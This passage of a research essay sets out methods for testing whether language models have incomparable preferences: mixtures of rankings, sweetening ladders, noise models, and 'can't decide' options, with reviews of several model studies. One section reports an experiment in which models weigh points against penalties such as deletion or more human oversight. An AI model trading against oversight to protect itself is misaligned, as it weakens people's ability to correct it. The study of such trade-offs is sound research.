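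The studies also set different standards. Chawla and colleagues asked whether a mixture of rankings predicts choices better than one Bradley-Terry ranking, while Wasson and colleagues asked whether any mixture reproduces the choice probabilities exactly. A mixture could predict better than one ranking and still fail the exact test. The results are therefore good reason to doubt that choices come from fixed scores with identical noise, but much weaker evidence that a model contains several complete rankings.

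The question matters to anyone looking for incomparability, because a mixture can produce the same results in these tests and in sweetening tests. An experiment could settle it by using the same models and items for both approaches and keeping each wording separate. Researchers would show every pair in both orders with several sets of labels, read the token probabilities, and average the log-odds to remove position and label effects. They could then compare a mixture with Bradley-Terry and Thurstonian models, including one with correlated noise, on pairs left out of the fit. If the mixture's advantage disappeared within a single wording, pooling the wordings would be the likely cause.

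For models that reason before answering, researchers could also test whether one ranking governs several choices in the same reply. Suppose a model puts return first in 60% of its replies and safety first in 40%, and it reasons once before choosing between two unrelated pairs of portfolios. Under a mixture of the two rankings, each reply would follow one of them, so the model would take the riskier portfolio both times or the safer one both times. If it made the two choices independently at the same rates, they would match in only 52% of replies.

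A high rate of matching could also come from the model copying its first answer. To check, the researchers could replace the first answer with the opposite one, leave the reasoning unchanged, and see whether the second answer changes. If the second answer follows the replacement, the model is copying. If it follows the reasoning, the same priorities are guiding both choices, at least within that reply.

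## Testing whether small improvements move the choice

Transitivity tests use a given set of options. An evaluator who suspects that two particular options are incomparable can instead create a third by slightly improving one of them. *Moderate Utility* (He and Natenzon, 2023) traces this idea to the economist Nicholas Georgescu-Roegen in 1958 and retells a version by the statistician L. J. Savage. A child cannot choose between a bicycle and a pony. The shop owner offers a second bicycle, identical except for a bell, and the child still hesitates between it and the pony. But the child immediately chooses the bicycle with the bell over the one without.

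### What noise and incomparability predict

Let A be the portfolio with a 5% return and a 10% standard deviation, B the one with a 12% return and a 20% standard deviation, and A+ a version of A with a slightly higher return. Suppose a model chooses A over B 50% of the time and A+ over A 98% of the time. If each option has a fixed score and the same noise applies to all of them, A and B have equal scores, so the model should also choose A+ over B 98% of the time. If A and B are incomparable and the model picks between them at random, A+ may also be incomparable with B, in which case the model would still choose A+ about 50% of the time. That rate should plateau near 50% over a range of improvements to A.

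The plateau is only an indirect sign of incomparability, because forced choices require the model to pick an option every time, which builds completeness into the answers. Regenwetter et al. (2010) make this point about experiments on people.

Twenty answers are usually enough to tell 98% from 50%. A true rate of 98% gives 15 or fewer choices of A+ about once in 26,000 experiments, while a true rate of 50% does so 99% of the time. Confirming that the rate lies between 45% and 55% takes about 380 answers for every improvement tested, so reading token probabilities is better where possible.

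Incomparability doesn't predict how wide the plateau will be. *A Dominance Argument Against Incompleteness* (2024), which argues against incomparability, assumes only that some slight improvement would leave two incomparable outcomes incomparable, and suggests that believers in incomparability will find this hard to deny. If the first improvement tips the choice, the options may be comparable after all, or the improvement may have been too large. The plateau does have an upper limit, because once A's return reaches 12%, A matches B's return at half the risk, and anyone who dislikes risk should take it.

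### Running the test

1. Start with a pair that splits evenly under every wording, after removing position and label effects.
2. Build a ladder for each option. For A, this could mean returns of 5.1%, 5.2% and so on, with a few steps below 5% as well.
3. Ask the model to choose between neighbouring steps, in both orders, to check that it values each improvement.
4. Compare each step on A's ladder with B, and each step on B's ladder with A. Report the two orders separately, because a strong position effect can look like a plateau.
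5. Keep going up the ladder until the choice tips.

The slope of the plateau is the change in log-odds against B divided by the change in log-odds against the original A. If the options have fixed scores with equal noise, the slope should be 1. In this example, each extra 0.1% of return adds 1 to the log-odds against A, and the slope in the last column is 0.03.

| Return on A+ | Chosen over A | Over B, fixed scores | Over B, plateau |
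|---|---|---|---|
| 5.0% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 5.1% | 73% | 73% | 51% |
| 5.2% | 88% | 88% | 51% |
| 5.3% | 95% | 95% | 52% |
| 5.4% | 98% | 98% | 53% |

The width is the range of returns over which the rate against B stays between 45% and 55%. With fixed scores, it runs from 4.98% to 5.02%. With a slope of 0.03, it runs from about 4.3% to 5.7% if the pattern continues in both directions. Reporting the slope and the width is more informative than reporting a verdict from a single improvement, because that verdict depends on the size of improvement the evaluator chose.

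The evaluator selects only pairs on which the model's choices split evenly, so the test will miss any incomparable options that the model chooses between by a firm rule, like a person who always takes the better-paid job.

### A noisy option can imitate a plateau

A plateau on one side is weak evidence, because a Thurstonian model with separate variances can produce one. Give A, A+ and B means of 0, 0.5 and 0, and standard deviations of 0.15, 0.15 and 3. Then

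P(A+ over A) = Φ(0.5 / √(0.15² + 0.15²)) = Φ(2.36) = 0.99

P(A+ over B) = Φ(0.5 / √(0.15² + 3²)) = Φ(0.17) = 0.57

The improvement is large compared with the noise in A but tiny compared with the noise in B. Every option has a mean value, so the means form a complete ranking, yet replacing A with A+ barely changes how often the model chooses B.

Improving B as well shows the difference. If B+ also has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 3, it beats B only 55% of the time, so it fails the check that the model reliably chooses the improved option over the original. B+ would need a mean of about 7 to beat B 95% of the time, and it would then beat A 99% of the time, so there would be no plateau on that side.

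The same argument works for any choice of variances. Suppose A and B split evenly, so their means are equal, and suppose the evaluator finds a double plateau:

- A+ beats A, and B+ beats B, at least 95% of the time.
- A+ beats B, and B+ beats A, at most 55% of the time.

For a normal distribution, 95% corresponds to a gap of 1.645 standard deviations and 55% to a gap of 0.126. The gap between the means of A+ and A is therefore at least 1.645 × √(σA+² + σA²). It is also the gap between A+ and B, which is at most 0.126 × √(σA+² + σB²). Squaring both and dividing gives

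σA+² + σB² ≥ 171 × (σA+² + σA²)

so B's variance must be more than 170 times A's. Repeating the steps with B+ shows that A's variance must be more than 170 times B's. Both cannot be true.

The result holds for any shape of noise, even if A and B don't split exactly evenly. If A+ beats A at least 95% of the time and their values vary independently, there is a threshold such that A+ is above it and A is at or below it, each at least 77.6% of the time. B+ and B have such a threshold too. If A's threshold is the higher of the two, A+ beats B at least 0.776 × 0.776, or 60%, of the time. If B's is higher, B+ beats A at least that often. A double plateau below 55% therefore rules out every model in which each option has its own independent noise.

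### Two firm rankings

Independence is essential to that argument. Suppose a model follows one of two complete rankings, each half the time:

- A+, A, B+, B
- B+, B, A+, A

Both rankings put A+ above A and B+ above B, so each improved option beats its original 100% of the time. The first ranking puts both versions of A above both versions of B, and the second does the reverse, so A+ beats B 50% of the time, and B+ beats A just as often. The result is an exact double plateau, even though neither ranking has a gap. These two rankings are a small case of the mixtures that Chawla and colleagues fitted.

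Noise that an option shares with its improved version has the same effect. Someone's enthusiasm for Paris may vary from day to day, and the appeal of a Paris trip with a cash bonus varies with it. For example, suppose each option has its own noise with a standard deviation of 0.15, and each pair, A and A+ or B and B+, also shares separate noise with a standard deviation of 3. If each improvement is worth 0.5, A+ beats A 99% of the time but beats B only 55% of the time, and B+ beats B and A at the same rates.

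These two explanations are closely related, since each draw of the shared noise puts the four options in some order. But with two rankings, the rate stays at exactly 50% until the improvement is large enough to lift A above B in the second ranking, then jumps, whereas with shared noise it rises slowly from the start. Incomparability could produce either pattern, depending on how the model picks between options it doesn't rank.

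### Whether alternating counts as indecision

A chooser who alternates between two firm rankings is decisive on each occasion, but the rankings disagree about A and B. If we count as preferences only what both rankings share, the chooser prefers A+ to A and B+ to B, but has no preference between an option in one pair and an option in the other. This preference relation has gaps. The agents that Thornley and colleagues want to train would have the same structure, with no preference between short and long runs.

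Any strict preference relation that is transitive but leaves some pairs of options unranked can be written as the comparisons on which some set of complete rankings agree. A mixture of complete rankings and a single ranking with gaps may therefore describe the same model behaviour.

Chawla and colleagues call a model that works this way a "parliament of thoughts". They suggest that it could arise because models learn from text by millions of people with incompatible values, and then from feedback by many annotators. They also point out that a user sees only one sampled response. The difference between the two accounts could matter to that user, because a definite set of priorities supports an answer that follows a firm ranking, but not one picked at random when the model has no ranking of the options. Even with a firm ranking, another user might get an answer based on the opposite priorities.

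A reasoning model can be asked to make both choices, A+ against B and B+ against A, in one reply, but this is only a partial check. If the model has two firm rankings, it should pick a version of A both times or a version of B both times. Frequent mismatches would be evidence against the two rankings, but matching choices would not establish them, because an undecided chooser may also settle on one side at the start and stay with it.

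When the model answers in one token, nothing in it switches between rankings. The double plateau is then just a pattern in the logits, with a gap of about 4 between A+ and A and almost none between A+ and B. It seems reasonable to call this indecision between A and B, as long as "indecision" describes the choices and not a hidden process behind them.

### Hard comparisons

Even a complete ranking that never changes can produce a flat response if some pairs are harder to compare than others. He and Natenzon study models of the form

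P(x over y) = F((u(x) − u(y)) / d(x, y))

where u is the value of an option, d is a distance that measures how different the two options are, and F is an increasing function. The same difference in value has less effect when the options are less alike. He and Natenzon prove that a set of choice rates fits this form exactly when it satisfies moderate stochastic transitivity. In the sweetening test, that condition requires only that A+ beat B more than 50% of the time. A rate of 50.1% is enough, and no realistic number of answers could tell it from 50%.

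A small improvement can have a weak effect on people's choices even when the options are comparable. In a 1969 experiment by Tversky and Russo, described by He and Natenzon, prison inmates in Michigan judged which of two rectangles was larger. When the rectangles had equal areas but different shapes, the inmates' choices split 50–50. They chose a slightly larger rectangle 85% of the time when the other had a similar shape, but only 67% of the time when the shapes differed. Areas are always comparable, so the weaker response must have come from the difficulty of comparing different shapes.

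In a second experiment, Soltani, De Martino and Camerer adjusted a risky and a safe lottery until each of 21 students was about equally likely to choose either. The researchers then offered lotteries that were plainly better or worse than the safe one.

| Changed option | Chosen over the similar option | Chosen over the different option | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger rectangle | 85% | 67% | 0.41 |
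| Better lottery | 95% | 78% | 0.43 |
| Worse lottery | 4% | 33% | 0.22 |

The three slopes in the last column, calculated from the choice rates, are all well below 1, so fixed scores with equal noise do not fit. The improvements still clearly moved the choice, since none of the slopes is close to 0. A language model with a slope of 0.4 would resemble people making hard comparisons, and only a much lower slope would suggest a different explanation.

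### Overlooking the improvement

A model may also fail to take the improvement into account. When it compares A+ with A, the extra return is the only difference between them. When it compares A+ with B, the extra return is a small part of a large difference and can easily have no effect. If a model's choices respond to the improvement in a fraction q of answers, and it otherwise treats A+ like A, then

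P(A+ over B) = 0.98q + 0.5(1 − q)

A rate of 55% corresponds to a q of about 0.10. The model would have to miss the improvement in 90% of its comparisons with B but respond to it in almost all of its comparisons with A. This is plausible for a change from 5.0% to 5.1% in a long prompt.

If the model still splits its choices evenly when the ladder raises A's return above 12%, it isn't using the numbers at all. But a model could respond to an increase of seven percentage points and not to one of 0.4.

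A better control is to give the model a rule that makes the options comparable. *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity* (2024) used this approach with people, setting each option's value in advance so that errors could be observed. For the portfolios, the evaluator could tell the model to maximise the return minus 0.7 times the standard deviation. A and B then tie at −2, and a version of A with a return of 5.4% scores −1.6. If the model chooses the improved A no more often than the original, incomparability cannot be the reason. The model must be missing the improvement or getting the arithmetic wrong. If it chooses the improved A more often, it can use an improvement of this size, although the rule may have drawn attention to the numbers.

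The table shows how similar the explanations are. The row for a noisy B uses the standard deviations from the earlier example, and the last row assumes that the model overlooks the improvement in 90% of comparisons across the two pairs.

| Explanation | A+ over A | B+ over B | A+ over B | B+ over A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed scores, equal noise | 98% | 98% | 98% | 98% |
| Independent noise, much larger for B and B+ | 99% | 55% | 57% | 57% |
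| Two firm rankings | 100% | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| Noise shared within each pair | 99% | 99% | 55% | 55% |
| Incomparable, picked at random | 98% | 98% | 50% | 50% |
| Improvement overlooked | 98% | 98% | 55% | 55% |

A double plateau rules out the explanations in the first two rows, and the control with a stated rule can make the last one less likely. More answers to the same questions would not distinguish between the other three, because each can produce the same rates with small changes to its assumptions. The opposite result is more decisive. If the first small improvement tips the choice, whether it is made to A or to B, a wide gap between the two is very unlikely.

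### A ladder experiment on language models

*Incoherent Values?*, by the MINT research group, comes closest to this test among recent experiments on language models. The team took outcomes from *Utility Engineering* and had Claude Opus 4.6 write three worse and three better versions of each. In one set, the versions range from a person feeling faintly content for ten minutes to that person feeling the most intense happiness of their life.

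The team then used GPT-5.5 to audit the 146 ladders and kept 100. GPT-5.5 had to recover the full ranking of a ladder's seven steps. The audit was more lenient about whether each step changed only the intended property. On that test, 9 ladders passed and 22 failed, and the team counted the 115 inconclusive ones as acceptable.

Each model compared every step with 30 fixed outcomes, ten times in each order at temperature 0. For each fixed outcome, this gives a curve showing how often the model chose the improving outcome at each of the seven steps. The main measure is the share of curves that never fall as the outcome improves. The paper calls this "strict monotonicity", but flat curves also count, so a model whose choice rate never changed would score 100%.

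Flat curves seem to be common in at least one model, Claude Opus 4.6. The paper describes its average curves as notably flat, although the model nearly always ordered the steps correctly when it compared them directly. With reasoning on, 80.1% of its curves never fell, but only 58.0% had a statistically significant upward trend. At least 22% of its curves therefore never fell but gave no clear evidence that the improvements affected its choices.

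The choice rates don't fit the sweetening pattern, although the result resembles it. The paper reports that models were usually decisive, with rates near 0 or 1 rather than 0.5. A curve that stays at 100% probably means even the worst version of the outcome beats the fixed alternative. Saving many lives will beat a small cash prize however much the prize improves, and we don't need a gap in the ranking to explain that. The team used the same 30 alternatives for every ladder and did not look for ones that were evenly matched with the original outcome.

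The rates are harder to interpret at temperature 0, because a pair with almost equal logits can still produce a rate of 0 or 1, and a rate of 0.5 usually means that the model chose by the options' position. A plateau of random, even splits is therefore very unlikely to appear.

Turning reasoning on raised the share of curves that never fell, which the team interprets as greater coherence. But it also lowered the share with a significant upward trend.

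| Model | Never falls: reasoning off / on | Significant rise: reasoning off / on |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% / 58.2% | 86.1% / 76.8% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% / 74.3% | 82.3% / 70.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% / 58.6% | 77.2% / 66.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% / 80.1% | 63.5% / 58.0% |

Flatter curves would cause both changes, so some of the apparent gain in coherence may come from models giving the same answer at every step rather than following the improvements more closely.

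A model can also choose an option less often as the option improves. In an example on the *Incoherent Values?* website, GLM-4.5 Hybrid chose between the happiness ladder and saving one alligator from death. Its rate of choosing happiness fell at two of the steps up, including the last. Neither a stable ranking with equal noise nor a perfectly flat plateau predicts a true fall. The wording of the steps could have caused the falls, since the top step is much longer than the others and mentions tears. A model might be more sensitive to wording when the options are incomparable, because its values would not settle the choice, but a model with a complete ranking can be sensitive to wording too.

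Without reasoning, the share of curves that never fell varied by topic, averaging 68% for outcomes about life and species, 40% for religion and 38% for personal freedom. The team links the low figures to real disagreement in the training text, and one might also expect values to be incomparable where people disagree. But these results are only suggestive, because religion had one ladder, personal freedom three, and life and species four. A few oddly worded steps could account for the difference.

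The experiment gives some evidence against very wide plateaus. Knowing a step's position on its ladder significantly improved predictions of held-out choices for about 95% of ladders, pooled across models. Improvements therefore changed at least some choices on nearly every ladder, though the steps were often large.

### Raising the cost to the model

*Beyond Mimicry* (Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck, 2025) varied the size of a penalty or reward instead of improving an outcome. Models played a game in which they could take 1, 2 or 3 points, and the stated goal was to maximise their points. In five versions, taking 3 points led to a penalty for the model, such as deletion, less computing capacity or more human oversight. In the sixth, taking 2 points earned the model free time. The researchers set the penalty or reward at levels from 0 to 10 and collected 50 answers at each level.

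They fitted a logistic curve to the rate at which each model took 3 points:

log-odds of taking 3 points = β₀ + β₁ × level

The researchers call the level at which the model is evenly split, −β₀/β₁, the switch point. Of 48 combinations of model and scenario, 23 showed a significant effect of the level, and 15 had a switch point between 0 and 10. The researchers detected no trade-off in 26 combinations.

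A model that takes 3 points every time in this experiment, whatever the penalty, is following its instructions and clearly prefers the points, so its flat curve is not a plateau between evenly matched options. The experiment also doesn't compare penalty levels directly, so it doesn't show that a model would rather have a penalty of 4 than one of 5. A flat curve could therefore mean that the model doesn't care about the penalty or that the numbers on the scale mean little to it.

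Neither experiment can distinguish incomparability from firm but alternating rankings, hard comparisons or inattention. To rule out some of these explanations, researchers would have to start with evenly split pairs, improve both options in steps that the model has been shown to value, and measure the choice probabilities at a temperature above 0.

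## Letting the model decline to choose

Almost every test so far has forced the model to pick an option, so it cannot record indecision. Evaluators can add a third answer, such as "equal" or "can't decide", but this helps only if they can work out why a model uses or avoids it.

### What each way out reports

| Third answer | Most natural reading | Other reasons to choose it |
|---|---|---|
| "They are equally good" | Indifference | Reluctance to take sides |
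| "It depends" | Missing context | A habit of qualifying answers about values |
| "I need more information" | Missing facts | Avoiding responsibility for the choice |
| "I can't decide" | Indecision | A trained refusal |
| "Flip a coin" | Indifference or indecision | A view that a lottery is the fair method |
| Pay to defer the choice | Indecision | Hope that someone else will choose better |

An evaluator can check some of these readings. Suppose a model calls portfolios A and B equal. It also calls B equal to A+, a version of A with a higher return, but it prefers A+ to A. These answers are inconsistent, because if A and A+ were both equal to B, the model would have no reason to prefer one to the other. The model may be using "equal" for options it doesn't rank because the menu has no better label.

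If the model answers "it depends", the evaluator can add the missing context to the prompt. If the model then chooses firmly, for example once the prompt includes the fact that the client retires next year, it had declined because it lacked that fact. If it still declines when the prompt specifies every relevant fact, indecision becomes a more plausible explanation.

Attaching a small loss to declining helps to rule out indifference. Suppose the model can choose a portfolio now or pass the decision to a colleague with the same information, which costs the client 0.1 percentage points of return whichever portfolio she gets. A model that is indifferent between A and B, and values the extra return, should choose now, because either portfolio at full return is better than both at the reduced return. A model with a weak preference should also choose now. Passing the decision on is therefore evidence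 of something else, most likely indecision. Choosing now is not evidence against indecision, since an undecided model can pick at random without reducing the client's return.

### The third answer has its own logit

When the reply is a single token, the model's probability of giving a third answer, "can't decide", comes from the same softmax as its probabilities of answering A or B. Suppose A and B both have a logit of 20 and the temperature is 1. If "can't decide" has a logit of 18, the model gives that answer 6% of the time. If "can't decide" has a logit of 22, the rate is 79%. The gap between A and B is zero in both cases, so training that encourages or discourages declining in general can change the rate without changing how the model compares the options.

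Softmax also automatically makes a model more likely to decline when two options are close. Suppose the logit for "can't decide" is always 1 below the average of the logits for A and B. The model then declines 16% of the time when A and B tie, but only 5% of the time when their logits are 22 and 18. A model that declines more often on close pairs may therefore have no special response to them.

### What people do when they can avoid choosing

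Experiments with people offer several designs to copy. In *Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization*, Agranov and Ortoleva (2015) compared three explanations for inconsistent choices: people's tastes vary, they make mistakes, or they randomize on purpose. In one part, subjects answered the same questions at widely spaced points, without knowing in advance that the questions would repeat. In another, they answered each question three times in a row and knew that they would. A large majority varied their answers in both parts, and the variation in the two parts was strongly correlated.

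Tastes have little time to change between consecutive copies of a question, so changed answers in the second part are better explained by deliberate randomization. For some questions, subjects could also pay a small fee to choose by simulated coin flip. Paying the fee is clearer evidence of a wish to randomize than changing an answer, which could be a mistake.

Dwenger, Kübler and Weizsäcker (2018) had subjects choose twice from the same set of lotteries, and chance determined which choice counted. The two choices differed for 28% of subjects. When a free coin flip was available, 53% used it to choose.

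People may want to randomize between two options without being indifferent between them. In *Ranges of Randomization*, Agranov and Ortoleva (2023) gave people lists of questions in which one option stayed the same and the other gradually improved. One list paired various sure sums of money with an even chance of $20 or nothing. In each question, subjects could take either option or randomize between them. Most subjects randomized in most questions, over ranges of values that the paper calls "very large". Indifference cannot explain a wide range, because only one sum can be worth exactly as much to a subject as the lottery.

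This is close to a sweetening test with a third answer at every step of the ladder. But a wide range doesn't establish incomparability either, because a person with a complete ranking may prefer a mixture of two options to either one alone. In *Revealed Preferences for Randomization*, Agranov and Ortoleva (2022) relate the evidence both to incomplete preferences and to theories in which people with complete rankings prefer mixtures. Cettolin and Riedl (2019) faced the same ambiguity when they let people randomize between a bet with known odds and one with unknown odds.

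Costa-Gomes and co-authors (2022) compared people who had to choose between goods every time with people who could pay a small cost to defer the choice. The second group's choices were generally more consistent. This may be because forcing people to choose produces arbitrary answers. Noise could also explain the result, because people who skip their closest comparisons will be more consistent on the rest, even if their preferences are complete.

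### Kidney patients and a coin flip

Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Who Gets the Kidney?*, asked language models which of two patients should receive the only available kidney and let them choose a coin flip instead. The prompt gives each patient's age, number of child dependents and drinks per day before diagnosis. Nine of the 14 scenarios vary one of these attributes, and the other five require a trade-off. Nine models, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, went through the scenarios 60 times at a temperature of 1. Within each run, a model's earlier answers stayed in its context, so its 14 answers were not independent.

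The researchers ran one version that forced a choice between two answers and another that added "Flip a coin" as a third. People chose the coin flip at a roughly similar rate across the scenarios, but the models rarely chose it. Claude 3.5 Haiku chose it more than the other models, but still much less than people did.

The team then replaced the coin with four other answers, one at a time: "Both patients deserve the kidney", "Neither patient deserves the kidney", "Both patients are too similar" and "I need more information". The models rarely chose any of them, but the wording affected how often Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash declined. One phrase is therefore not enough to measure a model's willingness to decline.

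The scenarios were poorly suited to testing for indecision in these models. In the forced version, only 2 of the 126 combinations of model and scenario split more evenly than 60–40, so the models mostly had the coin option in scenarios where they already made the same choice almost every time. A better test would first find pairs of options on which each model splits evenly and then add the coin.

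However, a model that chooses consistently when forced to may still flip the coin when allowed to. When the researchers removed the earlier answers from view, Gemini 1.5 Pro always flipped the coin in two scenarios where the patients differed only in how much they drank. DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3 70B always did so in one such scenario. When these three models had to choose in such scenarios, they picked the lighter drinker at least 98% of the time. They made those forced choices with the earlier answers in view, but removing the answers did not change which patient the models favoured in these scenarios.

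A forced-choice study would record a strong preference for the lighter drinker. The coin flips suggest that the models may consider drinking only when they have to choose, much as the person in the earlier example takes the better-paid job only when she has to. The models could also be treating drinking as irrelevant to who should get a kidney, which would make the patients equal rather than incomparable. Either way, allowing a third answer revealed a pattern that a search for evenly split pairs would have missed.

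The temperature check is harder to interpret. At a temperature of 2, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o flipped the coin almost every time, but they also produced a lot of gibberish, and the researchers resampled until they got a clear decision. Temperature alone can't change which one-token answer is most likely, so something else must have caused the coin flips, such as the garbled text in the models' replies. The coin flips are therefore not evidence of hidden indecision.

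### Comparing one model with many people

In the forced version, 17.3% of people's answers went against the majority, compared with 0.2% to 6.2% for the eight models in the same comparison. Dickerson and colleagues conclude that the models are more deterministic than human judgment. This is true of people as a group, but it doesn't show that any individual was less certain than a model, because the human answers come from many people while a model's 60 answers all come from the same model. If 83 people firmly favour one patient and 17 firmly favour the other, the group splits 83–17 although nobody is undecided.

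Each choice to flip a coin is one person's answer, so it is better evidence of indecision, but the group rate doesn't show who flipped. A rate of 20% could mean that everyone flips in a fifth of the scenarios or that a fifth of the people always flip. A similar rate in every scenario fits the second pattern better, since indecision about the patients should rise when they are closely matched. Some respondents may flip because they object to ranking patients by age or drinking.

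Other results from the study also suggest people differ in stable ways. A small neural network trained on everyone's answers correctly predicted 67% of new answers when the coin was available. Separate networks, each trained on 20 answers from one person, predicted 76% of that person's remaining answers. The two tests divided the data differently, so the comparison is rough. Asking the same people each question several times, as Agranov and Ortoleva did, would give the most useful human baseline.

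### Training models to flip the coin

Dickerson and colleagues also trained four open models on people's decisions by adjusting only a small set of added weights. The data came from 132 people who each judged 40 pairs of patients. The researchers trained the models on 30 decisions per person, 3,960 in total, and tested them on each person's remaining ten.

| Model | Correct before training | Correct after training |
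|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 41% | 57% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 46% | 59% |
| Qwen 3 14B | 45% | 66% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 41% | 56% |

In the version with a coin flip, none of the models used the coin before training, and all of them used it for a substantial share of answers afterwards. But more than 60% of their flips were in cases where the person had chosen a patient, and they didn't flip in more than 75% of the cases where the person had.

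Part of that mismatch was unavoidable. The models had to predict different people's answers without knowing who was answering, so when two people responded differently to the same pair, one prediction couldn't match both.

Training on a few thousand examples was enough to raise the rate of declining from zero. The models learned to imitate people's answers, which is not the same as acquiring gaps in their own preferences. Developers could presumably lower the rate just as easily. How often a model declines therefore depends at least partly on its training, even if its ranking of the options stays the same.

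### "Equal" and "depends" in moral dilemmas

Models sometimes give a neutral answer when they can. Mahajan and colleagues offered "Equal Preference" and "Depends" as answers in both parts of their study, the abstract comparisons of values and the moral dilemmas. In the abstract comparisons, each of the 24 models gave one of these answers between 48.2% and 100% of the time. Qwen3 8B mostly answered "Depends".

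The type of question probably explains much of the contrast with the kidney study. Whether privacy matters more than truthfulness depends on whose privacy is at stake and what the lie would be about, so even a person with a complete ranking of actual situations could reasonably answer "it depends" to every comparison between such values. The kidney prompts instead describe particular patients and ask for a decision.

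Neutral answers to the dilemmas are more informative because those prompts supply a context. The Llama 3.1 and Llama 4 models mostly picked a side, while variants of Mistral 3 8B gave neutral answers to nearly every dilemma. Since the dilemmas were the same, the difference must come from the models. They may have different preferences, but a general habit of answering or declining, learned in training, would produce the same pattern.

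The study can't distinguish between these explanations because each model answered at a deterministic setting, which hides how close each decision was. The reported rates also don't show whether the models declined on the dilemmas where their forced choices were close.

The correlation between abstract values and forced choices was higher once the team dropped neutral answers. As with the human deferral experiment, this doesn't require incomparability, because we would expect the same result if the neutral option removed weak preferences. When the models could give neutral answers in both parts, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many of them. In that setup, some models made too few decisive choices to support a reliable ranking.

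### Comparisons with no settled answer

An evaluator who asks about a model's own preferences doesn't know when declining is correct. Hosseini, Khanna and Wang (2026) avoided this problem in *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* by asking models about an imaginary agent's preferences. They gave the model the agent's ranking of single items, then asked which of two bundles the agent prefers.

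Suppose someone ranks pizza above sushi, sushi above curry and curry above soup. She should prefer pizza and curry to sushi and soup, because she ranks pizza above sushi and curry above soup. But her ranking doesn't determine whether she prefers pizza and soup to sushi and curry. Pizza is her favourite dish and soup her least favourite, and the ranking doesn't show how much she prefers one dish to another.

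The researchers tested GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the open model gpt-oss-120b on such pairs, with a prompt that allowed the answer "Can't decide". The models gave that answer in 0% to 20% of cases, depending on the model and the type of ranking. In at least 80% of cases, they picked the bundle with the highest-ranked single item, even when the other bundle held many more items, in some cases 20 against one.

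In a closer look at the replies, at most 17% of any model's answers mentioned that the model was making an assumption. Describing the items as real dishes in ordinary sentences made almost no difference for the two models tested this way. Sampling noise doesn't explain the results either, since the two models that allow a temperature of 0 never declined to choose at that setting.

The results were very different on a task in which the prompt listed pairwise preferences among 100 items, such as "a over b" and "b over c", and asked about two of the items. If a chain of preferences connects the two, the answer follows by transitivity; otherwise, the question has no settled answer. The table shows the results for lists of 150 preferences, first when the models answered freely and then when they chose from a menu that included "not enough information".

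| Model | Recognised that no answer follows: free / menu | Found the answer when one follows: free / menu |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 97% / 100% | 17% / 10% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50% / 100% | 100% / 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0% / 100% | 100% / 33% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 100% / 100% | 23% / 10% |

The answerable questions were hard because they needed a chain of length nine. Even so, the first column is misleading on its own. GPT-5.2 and gpt-oss-120b look excellent at recognising gaps, but they also failed to find most of the chains that existed. The menu led Claude to decline unanswerable questions, but also answerable ones. Only Gemini, with the menu, reliably told the two kinds of question apart. Any study of declining therefore needs control questions with a known answer.

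These experiments test reasoning about incomplete information, not the four models' own preferences. The imaginary agent might have a complete ranking of bundles that the prompt leaves out. But the bundle results do show that models can fill a gap with a simple rule and not report it. If a model treated gaps in its own preferences the same way, it would make consistent forced choices and almost never decline, so neither test would detect the gaps.

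### What the rate of declining can show

If a model rarely declines to choose, that is only weak evidence that its preferences are complete. Much of its training rewards giving an answer, and a question that lists two options looks like a request to pick one. The bundle experiment confirms that a model can fail to decline even when declining is correct and the prompt allows it.

Frequent declining is just as ambiguous. Developers train models to avoid taking sides on some contested subjects, so a model could decline to choose between options that it otherwise ranks firmly. If a model declines to compare two politicians even when one is plainly better by every standard in the prompt, it is probably responding to the topic.

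The pattern of declined choices across pairs is more useful than the overall rate. An evaluator could sort pairs into three groups by the model's forced choices and its response to sweetening (a small improvement to one option), then allow both "equal" and "can't decide" as answers in a separate run.

| Type of pair | If the third answers report preferences | If the model declines on any close pair | If declining is a response to the topic |
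|---|---|---|---|
| Clear favourite | Picks the favourite | Picks the favourite | Same rate as other pairs on the topic |
| Even split that a small improvement tips | "Equal" | Either answer | Same rate as other pairs on the topic |
| Even split that stays flat | "Can't decide" | Either answer | Same rate as other pairs on the topic |

The most important comparison is between the two kinds of evenly split pair. Both are equally close, so the automatic link between close pairs and declining can't explain a difference between them. If the true rates of "can't decide" were 30% for flat pairs and 10% for the others, an evaluator would need about 62 pairs of each kind, with one answer per pair, for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Repeating the question for one pair can't replace adding more pairs, because an odd phrase in that pair would affect every answer.

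The check would also help distinguish indecision from alternation between two firm rankings, which sweetening can't do. A model that alternates has a definite answer each time, so it should rarely choose "can't decide", even though its forced choices split evenly and stay flat. Choosing that answer often on flat pairs would suggest indecision rather than alternation. Choosing it rarely would be less informative, because an undecided model might still tend not to decline. The same applies to models trained to choose stochastically, which may have learned to mix their choices but not to decline.

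The kidney study allows a very rough version of this check for Gemini 1.5 Pro. When forced to choose, the model split most evenly, 48–52, between a patient with one dependent and a patient with two. The only coin flips Dickerson and colleagues describe for this model came in the drinking scenarios, where its forced choices were unanimous. In this limited evidence, declining did not coincide with close choices.

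Even if the model declined mostly on the flat pairs, that would not show whether the options were incomparable or just hard to compare. A model might have a ranking but answer "can't decide" because it can't work out where the two options fall on it. The control with a stated rule helps here too, because the rule makes every pair of portfolios comparable. A model that declined because it had no ranking should now choose whenever the rule gives a winner. If it still declines, the cause is more likely to be trouble with the arithmetic or a trained habit of declining.
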